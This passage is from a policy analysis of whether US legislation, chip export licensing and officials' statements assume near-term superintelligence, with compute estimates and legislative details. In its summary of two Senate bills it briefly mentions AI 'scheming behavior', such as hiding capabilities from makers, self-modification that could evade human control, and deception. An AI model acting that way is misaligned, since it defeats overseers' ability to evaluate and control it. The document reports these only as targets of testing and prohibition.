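5. Draw up a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with guardrails that keep human decision-making where practical and a way for people to override the machine.
6. Analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, "including artificial general intelligence", and develop ways to defend against it.

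No other federal measure examined so far deals with AGI so directly. The first duty is especially striking because lawmakers seldom order a department to write a policy for governing machines nobody has built. They also chose senior officials for the committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members include the second-in-command of each service.

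Congress did not define AGI, however. The section defines only artificial intelligence and "innovation ecosystem", a term used only to decide which organizations may send representatives. Lawfare notes that people commonly understand AGI as AI that could automate most jobs that require human thought. The committee could adopt that definition, or a much weaker one that a system the department already owns would meet.

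Congress also took no view on when AGI might arrive, and instead asked the committee to look at several time horizons. It provided no staff or budget, so the Pentagon has to find both from what it already has. By the earlier rule for hedges, a precaution that takes so few resources is worth taking even if the chance of AGI in the next few years is only one or two percent. Section 1535 therefore shows that Congress considered AGI possible enough to study. In 2024 the US-China Commission had asked for a crash program to build AGI, and Congress responded by requiring the committee to meet quarterly and write a report.

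Another part of the same act, section 1533, suggests that its drafters did not expect very fast progress. It requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses by June 2027, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year. If Congress had thought AGI was likely by 2028, it would have wanted those assessments much sooner.

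The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public material showing that it existed or had met, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. They calculate that even if the Pentagon set it up on time, the committee may hold only three or four meetings before its report is due on 31 January 2027. They worry that the senior members will delegate the work to subordinates who write an acceptable report and put off the hard decisions.

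At least one senator has stressed the committee's importance for competition with China. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) reports that the Indiana Republican wrote to Hegseth about it in March and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. The committee expires at the end of 2027, a strange date to choose for anyone who expected AGI in 2028, though Congress could extend it.

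### Two bills that define superintelligence

The lawmakers who write most plainly about superintelligence want more control over its development or a ban on it. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the earlier of the two main bills on 29 September 2025. Its text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

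A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The testers would look for what the senators call "scheming behavior", such as a system hiding its abilities from its makers, and for signs that a system might escape human control.

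The bill opens with a statement of what Congress believes. One clause refers to the present "as artificial intelligence advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". That is nearly a forecast of AGI, though without a date, and nothing like it appears in the Action Plan or in Trump's orders. The senators go on to define artificial superintelligence as AI with all of three characteristics:

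- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, in pursuit of broad goals.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

This definition includes many systems that others would call AGI, because a machine only has to match people to meet the second condition. The third condition covers self-improvement and loss of control, so the senators made danger part of the definition.

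The bill's sponsors were more cautious about what to do. The Department of Energy would prepare options for government oversight, up to nationalization, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". The program is therefore a hedge, meant partly to find out whether superintelligence is likely. A government that nationalized the leading laboratories might shut down their most dangerous work, or it might run the crash program that the US-China Commission wanted. The bill allows for "preventing or managing" superintelligence and leaves the choice to a later Congress. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, showed no further action by June 2026.

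A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026 and in the House (H.R. 10538) the next day. According to The Standard, the House bill generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold.

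A common rule of thumb shows what these numbers mean. Training takes about six operations for every parameter in the model and every token, or piece of text, that it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learned from 17 trillion tokens would need

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25

operations, and would just qualify under the House bill. With the same text, it would need about a trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

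Such thresholds measure the computation used to train a model rather than its abilities. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that required 10^26 operations today would require 10^25 in a little over three years. Sanders and Casar's proposed AI secretary would adjust the threshold every year. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Congress would have to approve any change to the definition, which could easily be too slow to keep up with progress.

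The bill's two sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. In the version they introduced, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system that only matches human performance no longer meets this test. But the sponsors kept a separate test based on the power to do catastrophic harm, so the ban would still cover a machine that could overthrow the federal government, even if it did everything else badly.

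The bill has several parts beyond the ban:

- Development of advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system.
- Afterwards, companies would submit plans before developing such a system and need final approval before releasing it.
- The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify itself.
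- A company that broke the rules could face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Sanders and Casar cited recent events as their reason for the bill. Their release says people had learned "over the past few months" that AI can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. MeriTalk reports that Sanders' office called the bill necessary because of the break-ins. But Sanders already wanted to slow the industry down. On 25 March 2026, before the break-ins came to light, he introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The summer's events strengthened his case and probably won him more allies.

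The removal test gives different results for different parts of the bill. The ban on superintelligence is a precaution that would do no harm if superintelligence is impossible, because nobody could break it. Rules against releasing models that help make weapons or hack computers are easy to justify by what AI can already do. The pause is much harder to justify that way, because it would stop nearly all work on the most advanced models, including work on harmless uses, until a new department is staffed.

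Even so, a supporter of the pause doesn't have to think that superintelligence is likely. Suppose the pause cost $1 trillion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1,000 trillion, roughly eight or nine years of world output (both figures are invented). The pause would be worthwhile if the chance of that catastrophe were above 0.1 percent. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the pause would prevent the catastrophe. If another country built the same machine during the pause, the United States would have paid the trillion dollars and suffered the catastrophe anyway.

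Sanders and Casar say the government should seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping. Casar told reporters he had heard the objection, from some in the technology industry and others, that an agreement should come before any mandatory pause at home. Pausing first might show good faith, but it would also give up some of America's bargaining power.

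The sponsors' language suggests that they see more than a small chance of superintelligence soon. Sanders called AI an existential threat and said that Congress must act "before it is too late", which makes little sense if superintelligence is decades away. The bill's supporters in the industry include Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself, he said that on the present course the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

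The idea that superintelligence may come soon has reached Congress, where those who state it most plainly use it to argue against racing. They accept that whoever builds such machines could gain enormous power, but they reject the assumption that the builder would stay in control. Most of the administration's measures, by contrast, promote faster development without addressing what it might lead to.

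### Congress after the November elections

The two bills' chances have improved because Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but they are still unlikely to become law. If they have not passed into law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda on "day 1", The Standard reports. But Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat supported the ban, which is unlikely, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

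More moderate bills have better prospects. The FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and reports of AI incidents. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a frontier model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". A model that could help someone start a pandemic would justify that power, so the case for the bill does not depend on superintelligence. The bill would also be useful if superintelligence came, because the secretary could stop a company from using a model internally as well as from releasing it.

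Since the election, some Democrats have started to address recursive self-improvement explicitly in their proposals. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan, who had worked on the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was revising the bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring describe two stricter plans. Representative Ro Khanna of California reportedly intends to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, and Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, would ban both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

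Trahan's version is mainly a precaution. Companies already use AI in their research, so auditors have something to inspect, and an early warning would be valuable if AI began to speed up its own development. Khanna and El-Sayed come closer to assuming that superintelligence is near, since a prohibition is justified only if the thing prohibited is fairly near or extremely dangerous.

Voters had broader concerns. In one exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers, though a person can oppose a data center because of the electricity bill. In the House, more than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to investigate when AI systems malfunction or fall into the wrong hands and to help write bills, work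 that prepares for more incidents like the summer's.

The Pentagon's report on AGI is due four weeks after the new Congress convenes, and the law requires the department to publish the unclassified part.

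## Chip sales to China as a test of belief

On 8 December 2025, ten days before he signed the defense act that told the Pentagon to study AGI, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its AI chips, to approved customers in China. The decision suggests an argument about what the government believes:

1. Building a superintelligence would take a great deal of compute, and China has less of it than the United States.
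2. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and a decisive strategic advantage for whoever built it first, would keep compute away from its closest rival.
3. The American government licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to that rival.
4. So the American government does not hold both of those expectations.

Step 2 is the weak step because officials might hold both expectations and still allow the sales. They might think the chips will make little difference, want something in return, or have lost an argument with colleagues. The size of the sales matters too, since a believer would lose very little by allowing a token sale.

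### From the H20 to the H200

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a license for the H20 too, which stopped the sales. The administration reversed itself in July. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reported that it had promised Nvidia the licenses and given AMD, a competing American chipmaker, similar assurances about its MI308 chip.

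During trade talks with China in Geneva and London that spring, American officials had insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion. After the reversal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restrictions "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". "They had things we wanted, we had things they wanted," he said. The United States mainly wanted rare-earth minerals, which go into many high-tech products.

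The H200 decision went further, because the H200 is a much stronger chip. Its purpose was "to strengthen national security", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The Bureau is the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a license for any chip of this class. In January 2026 it issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule under which it judges each application on its merits if the seller meets certain conditions:

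- The seller ships China at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States.
- The exports do not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips before they leave.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that nobody unauthorized uses the chips remotely.

The government also takes 25 percent of the revenue. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the government collects the money as an import duty, since chips made abroad must enter the United States before going on to China.

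The Bureau says these conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's in capability or supply. Under the first condition, Chinese customers could receive 500,000 H200s if American customers had received a million. This limit makes sense in a long contest, where a country benefits from each year it stays ahead. But in a race for a decisive advantage, the leader would want the longest possible lead, which each sale shortens.

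### Licenses and shipments

The scale of the licensing became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reported that Alibaba had wanted about 950,000, so the department did ration the chips.

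Those four companies account for 31 percent of the approved total, and all of them are now on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on the list for the whole licensing period. The Pentagon added the other three in February, removed them, and added them again in June.

Far fewer chips reached China. In late February 2026, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* attributed this partly to Beijing turning down its own companies' purchases. No approved chip had shipped by May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, spoke of "very few shipments", according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) from the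 Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank.

Sales then picked up. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October, about 2.2 percent of its data-center revenue. Soon afterwards it stopped shipping them, including those already licensed. Nobody has published the number of chips delivered. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, about a tenth of the number the department had approved.

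### How much training the chips could do

An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. If all 880,000 licensed chips were H200s and worked together for that long, they would supply

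880,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^27

operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The licensed chips could therefore have supplied some six times as much.

The licenses also covered AMD's MI325X, and the committee's document doesn't show how many chips of each type the department approved. The January rule sets a ceiling of 21,000 on a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits it works with. At 16 bits, that is about 1.3 × 10^15 operations a second. If every licensed chip were at that ceiling, the total would be 4 × 10^27. It would be lower if some were weaker.

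Both totals are upper bounds on what the buyers could have done in practice. Most of the chips never shipped, and the licenses were spread over many competing companies that need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. The table applies the same assumptions to other quantities.

| Chips | Number | Operations in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | 1.2 × 10^28 | 23 times |
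| Approved | 880,000 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 6 times |
| Approved for Tencent | 150,000 | 5.2 × 10^26 | About equal |
| Sold in the quarter to October, at the assumed price | 80,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 | About half |

Tencent alone had permission to buy enough chips to match the computing power used to train Grok 4 in a little over three months. By late 2026, that would have helped it catch up with the American frontier of 2025, which is valuable to a company but wouldn't put it in the lead. Anyone who expected recursive self-improvement would also worry about how many automated AI researchers a rival could run continuously on those chips.

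The number of chips officials approved is better evidence of what they were willing to risk than the smaller figure of 80,000. An official could believe that superintelligence is near and still not worry about a rival getting 80,000 chips. But officials approved eleven times that number, and they could not have known then that Beijing would hesitate or that Nvidia would stop.

### The rule on rented chips

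Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rented computing time on them from data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and neighboring countries, which had bought the chips legally. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how these countries became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as demand inside China fell.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule against this, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million on the same performance scale, summed over all the chips that serve such customers, which is equivalent to about 750 H200s. Data centers already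 above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

In 100 days, 750 H200s would supply about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, or a two-hundredth of Epoch's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4. A limit that low would keep Chinese companies from training a frontier model on rented chips, which is what a government with the superintelligence premise would want. Yet the same department had allowed Tencent to buy 200 times as many chips as the company can now rent in one place without a license. The rented chips might be newer models than the H200, which would explain some of the difference, but no single theory of the race easily explains both numbers.

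The two policies probably had different authors. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau said, unusually, that its own rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets that phrase as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

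The rule passes the removal test because it makes sense without the assumption that superintelligence is near. Its official purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing export limits, and a government that wants to keep those limits for military reasons has to close the gaps in them. In the same announcement, the Bureau also restated the commercial aim of "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

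### Congress and the defense bill

Congress has been much more hostile to the sales than the White House has. Within two weeks of the H200 decision, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would have let two committees review chip licenses for China and possibly block them, much as Congress reviews arms sales. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, who has played down the idea that AGI is imminent, opposed it from the White House.

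The lawmakers' reasons were mostly military and industrial. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that members and expert witnesses at a hearing that month agreed that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could speed up China's AI and military programs. Those reasons would support a ban even if AI never got much better. So neither the sales nor a ban would prove whether US policy assumes that superintelligence is near.

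In July, lawmakers moved to add three export measures to the annual defense act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, has been under investigation over whether it passed restricted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, Senator Tim Scott, agreed to include them in the final defense bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do:

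- The AI Overwatch Act would now stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips. (Lau and colleagues, writing three days before, describe the ban as permanent.)
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking machines to China, after a period of negotiation with the allies that make them.

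As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the text of the defense bill, and neither chamber had held a final vote. Trump could veto the bill, but he wants the military spending it contains. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects that Trump will have to sign it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who wants tighter controls, said there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

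Eastland describes a ban on sales that would begin at Blackwell, one generation above the H200. Trump has already said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwell chips. The bill might therefore leave H200 sales to the Commerce Department's discretion and mostly stop a president from changing his mind about more advanced chips.

### The official case for selling

The administration's general case for exporting AI technology treats market share as the measure of victory. The Action Plan assumes that the largest ecosystem sets the world's standards. By this reasoning, a chip that an American company sells abroad is a gain for the United States. The export program of July 2025 follows the same reasoning. Groups of companies propose packages for foreign customers, and the government helps to sell them.

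Selling to China complicates such a policy because another goal of the Plan is to keep compute from adversaries. The argument for selling to China anyway has three parts.

The first argument is that sales would keep China's AI industry dependent on American suppliers, because developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. Washington could later threaten to cut off the supply. The second is that American technology should be the world's default. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* quotes Huang comparing it to the dollar as a global standard. The third is that if Nvidia leaves China, Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, gets a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips, and may later compete with Nvidia everywhere else. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*,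 an opinion piece otherwise sympathetic to the hawks, calls this the strongest argument against them.

Critics can answer that the Chinese government has wanted self-reliance in chips for years and will pursue it whatever Nvidia sells. Chinese buyers would then use American chips only until Huawei could replace them. And if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, H200 sales would add to China's supply without reducing Huawei's sales. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that demand is very strong, though companies that expect rationing may ask for more than they need.

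All three parts of the official case for selling rest on a long contest. Chinese dependence is worth having if the United States can exploit it in 2032, and a weaker Huawei matters most in the 2030s. If superintelligence instead arrived in 2029 and gave its owner a decisive advantage, Huawei's market share in 2035 would be irrelevant, but China would have had the H200s during the years that decided the contest. Most of the Action Plan merely omits the premise that superintelligence is near, but the case for selling works only if that premise is false or too improbable to matter.

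How improbable depends on how much the chips help. A government should sell if the benefit exceeds the expected loss, which is

*p* × *d* × *L*

where *p* is the probability that superintelligence comes soon and is decisive, *d* is the amount by which the sales raise China's chance of getting it first, and *L* is the loss if China does. Say that the sales are worth $10 billion to the United States and that *L* is $100 trillion (both invented). If the chips raise China's chance by one percentage point, selling makes sense only when *p* is below 1 percent. If they raise it by a tenth of a point, the limit is 10 percent. A seller who thought superintelligence likely would have to believe that the chips made almost no difference.

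### Why a believer might still sell

Lobbying can explain a good deal. Huang had pressed for the H200 decision for months and had built a close relationship with Trump. In late 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million lobbying against it. Some months before the H200 decision, Nvidia also gave a reported $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, a gift that Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, has questioned.

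In December 2026 an Nvidia lawyer told lawmakers that the company had shared the department's draft conditions of sale with its customers Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and then relayed their views to American officials, according to the committee's summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It isn't clear whether the department changed anything as a result.

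Lobbying weakens the inference but does not remove it. Lobbyists can easily persuade a president with no settled opinion on superintelligence that exports are good for America, but they would presumably find it much harder to persuade one who was convinced that these chips could decide who ruled the world.

Trade bargaining is a more plausible reason for someone who believes superintelligence is near to sell chips to China. China can restrict the supply of rare earths, and a shortage could slow American industry, perhaps including the companies that build AI. Someone who expected superintelligence in three years might reasonably sell China some weak chips to avoid that. This explanation fits the H20 quite well, since Bessent openly described its sale as part of a bargain. It fits the H200 less well, because that chip is much more useful to a rival and officials justified its sale by national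 security, not by anything China gave in return.

Disagreement among officials makes it hard to infer a single belief from the government's conduct. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that some officials thought the 2025 chip deals happened because cuts to the National Security Council and other bodies had left China technology policy "at the whim of the president". A former official compared the situation to building a nonproliferation regime with no physicists. A year later, the Council and the Treasury were directing the Commerce Department to tighten its rules. Some of these officials may expect superintelligence soon, but if so, they did not control the decision on the H200.

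The sales are also hard to reconcile with ordinary military competition. Even a government with no interest in superintelligence would have good reason not to supply Tencent, which the Pentagon had already linked to the Chinese military. The licenses therefore can't clearly show whether the government believes superintelligence is near. They best fit competition for markets, along with Trump's liking for deals.

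A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much these doubts matter. If a government engaged in ordinary competition would approve such sales half the time, and one that believes superintelligence is near would approve them only one time in ten, the approvals shift even odds to 5 to 1 against the government holding that belief. If lobbying and trade would lead a government with that belief to approve the sales one time in four, the odds are only 2 to 1.

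Finally, the government never offered China the best chips. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell and two behind Vera Rubin, Nvidia's current line, and the January rule kept the presumption of denial for everything above its ceiling. But a buyer can make up for weaker chips with more of them, though this takes more electricity and more complicated clusters. If a newer chip did two and a half times the work of an H200 (an assumed ratio), 880,000 H200s would equal about 350,000 of the newer ones. This weakens the argument, which a believer might make, that the policy was a compromise that kept the decisive technology at home. Selling the older model and keeping the newer one is a familiar way to protect a lead in an export business, but it offers much less protection in a race that a rival could win by accumulating enough compute.

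## What officials say they expect

The H200 sales are hard to interpret partly because several officials influenced them and may have had different aims. Their public remarks are more direct evidence of what they believe, as long as one separates forecasts from enthusiasm. In the table below, "near" means that the speaker expects machines to match or surpass people in most intellectual work within a few years, and "not near" means that the speaker rejects that expectation. A promise to win the race or a comparison with the Industrial Revolution counts as neither.

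Since September 2026, officials have used "superintelligence" for all AI, so the word alone is not evidence of what they expect. Replacing it with "AI" is a simple way to check whether a sentence still contains a forecast.

| Speaker | Role | Most relevant statement | View on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President | November 2026: Americans "just invented SI" | None expressed |
| JD Vance | Vice president | October 2025: AI is often "very dumb" | None expressed, though he doubts the most dramatic effects |
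| David Sacks | White House AI adviser until May 2026 | August 2025: predictions of a rapid takeoff were wrong | Not near |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser in 2025 | August 2025: the idea of imminent AGI has been proven wrong | Not near |
| Michael Kratsios | Science and technology assistant | September 2026: no reason to pause | None expressed |
| Chris Wright | Energy secretary | March 2025: AI is a new Manhattan Project | None expressed |
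| Emil Michael | Pentagon research chief | December 2025: no prize for second place | None expressed |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | October 2026: the risk of not being first is high | None expressed |
| Dean Ball | Main staff drafter of the Action Plan | December 2025: superintelligence is very likely in under 20 years | Likely, but not necessarily near |
| Ben Buchanan | AI adviser to President Biden | March 2025: something close to AGI within about four years | Near |
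| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser to Biden | October 2024: prepare for every possibility | Uncertain |

The only person here who clearly expected AGI, or something like it, within a few years worked for Biden.

### Trump

Trump wanted a new name for AI long before he ordered one. In his speech on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan appeared, he said he disliked anything artificial, called the technology "pure genius" and asked for the name to change. He gave much the same reason to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that "artificial" made it "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. His objection to the word stayed the same for fourteen months while the models improved a great deal, so the new name is weak evidence of what he expects from them.

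In the same speech he told the delegates, "Whoever wins, superintelligence wins. That's the group that wins." He may have meant, roughly, that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. But the statement is almost circular, and he didn't explain what the winner could do to everybody else.

Trump's comparisons with earlier technologies vary. In his post of 4 October 2026, quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), he wrote that "many say" Super Intelligence is "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". Six weeks later, in Shenzhen, he made the smaller claim that it was "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution". Both statements are about transformative AI, and in the first he was reporting other people's opinion. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence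 Regulations at APEC Meeting* also quotes him as saying in Shenzhen that Americans "just invented SI". If they have already invented it, he was describing today's chatbots and agents rather than making a prediction.

He has been more consistent about the warnings. Hindustan Times reports that he has repeatedly called them a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising them. At the United Nations he mocked the claim that AI could "kill us all", though he said the government would monitor the technology. He sounded a little more careful in Shenzhen, where he described SI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that he did not name but said needed managing.

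Trump's remarks are about a large and valuable industry in which America is ahead, and he has never publicly described superintelligence. His dismissal of the warnings doesn't rule out that he expects it soon, because he might dismiss them to stop anyone from slowing American companies down.

### Vance

Vice President Vance is at least familiar with the argument that superintelligence is near. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. In February, he had told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

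Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, but that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI. Vance has come closer in public to the full argument for racing to superintelligence than any other senior Trump official, because he allowed that the leader in AI might dominate everyone else. But he was answering a hypothetical question, and he gave no sign that he thought the scenario was likely.

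His other remarks in 2025 suggest that he didn't. At the Action Plan summit in July, an investor asked him about robots replacing workers. Singh (2025), in *VP JD Vance “Optimistic” About AI Automating US Jobs*, quotes Vance's answer that if robots were about to take everyone's jobs, "you would see labor productivity skyrocketing", whereas it was flat. He concluded that America had too little technology. This is a fair point about the machines that companies were using in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the machines of 2028, because productivity would be flat today whether a breakthrough was three years away or thirty.

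In October 2025 he told Newsmax (2025) that AI was "still, in many cases, very dumb". He praised its use in finding cancer treatments and worried about hackers, pornography and criminals who imitate a grandchild's voice. On jobs, he said automation was usually good and gave the example of cash machines, which people had expected to put bank clerks out of work.

By September 2026 Vance had different worries. That month several heads of AI companies called for more oversight, and a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned that AI might destroy humanity by 2030. Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*, relays an interview Vance gave the New York Post on 14 September. Vance said he saw no evidence that AGI would destroy human life. He was much more concerned about a slow erosion of privacy, and he suspected that the companies wanted rules that would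 let them act like a cartel. He also feared greater inequality, and argued that the fortunes made in the Industrial Revolution had helped bring about fascism and communism in Europe.

He went further in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December. CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026) reports that he warned robots would not take every job but could leave Americans as something like wage slaves in their own country. Yet The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* reports that he also said superintelligence "will be just fine" on one condition: "man must be in control of the robots, not the other way around". He was mostly talking about censorship, rather than a machine that escapes its makers, and he asked Congress to protect free speech.

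Vance has changed his mind about who will benefit from AI, or at least changed what he tells voters. In 2025 he said automation would raise wages, but by the end of 2026 he was saying it might leave people dependent on a few rich owners. He has not said that he expects AGI sooner. His party had just lost both chambers of Congress after a campaign in which AI was a large issue, so he had good reason to talk about workers whatever he thought of the technology.

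### Sacks and Krishnan

David Sacks is the only senior official to have published a detailed argument against near superintelligence. He posted it on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 and less than three weeks after he signed the introduction to the Action Plan. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the full text, which begins with the claim that "the Doomer narratives were wrong."

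As Sacks described it, the doomers' theory was that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a "godlike superintelligence". He thought three facts contradicted this:

- The leading models scored about the same on standard tests.
- Companies kept overtaking one another, which he said should not be possible in a rapid takeoff.
- Models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, and no single model was becoming best at everything.

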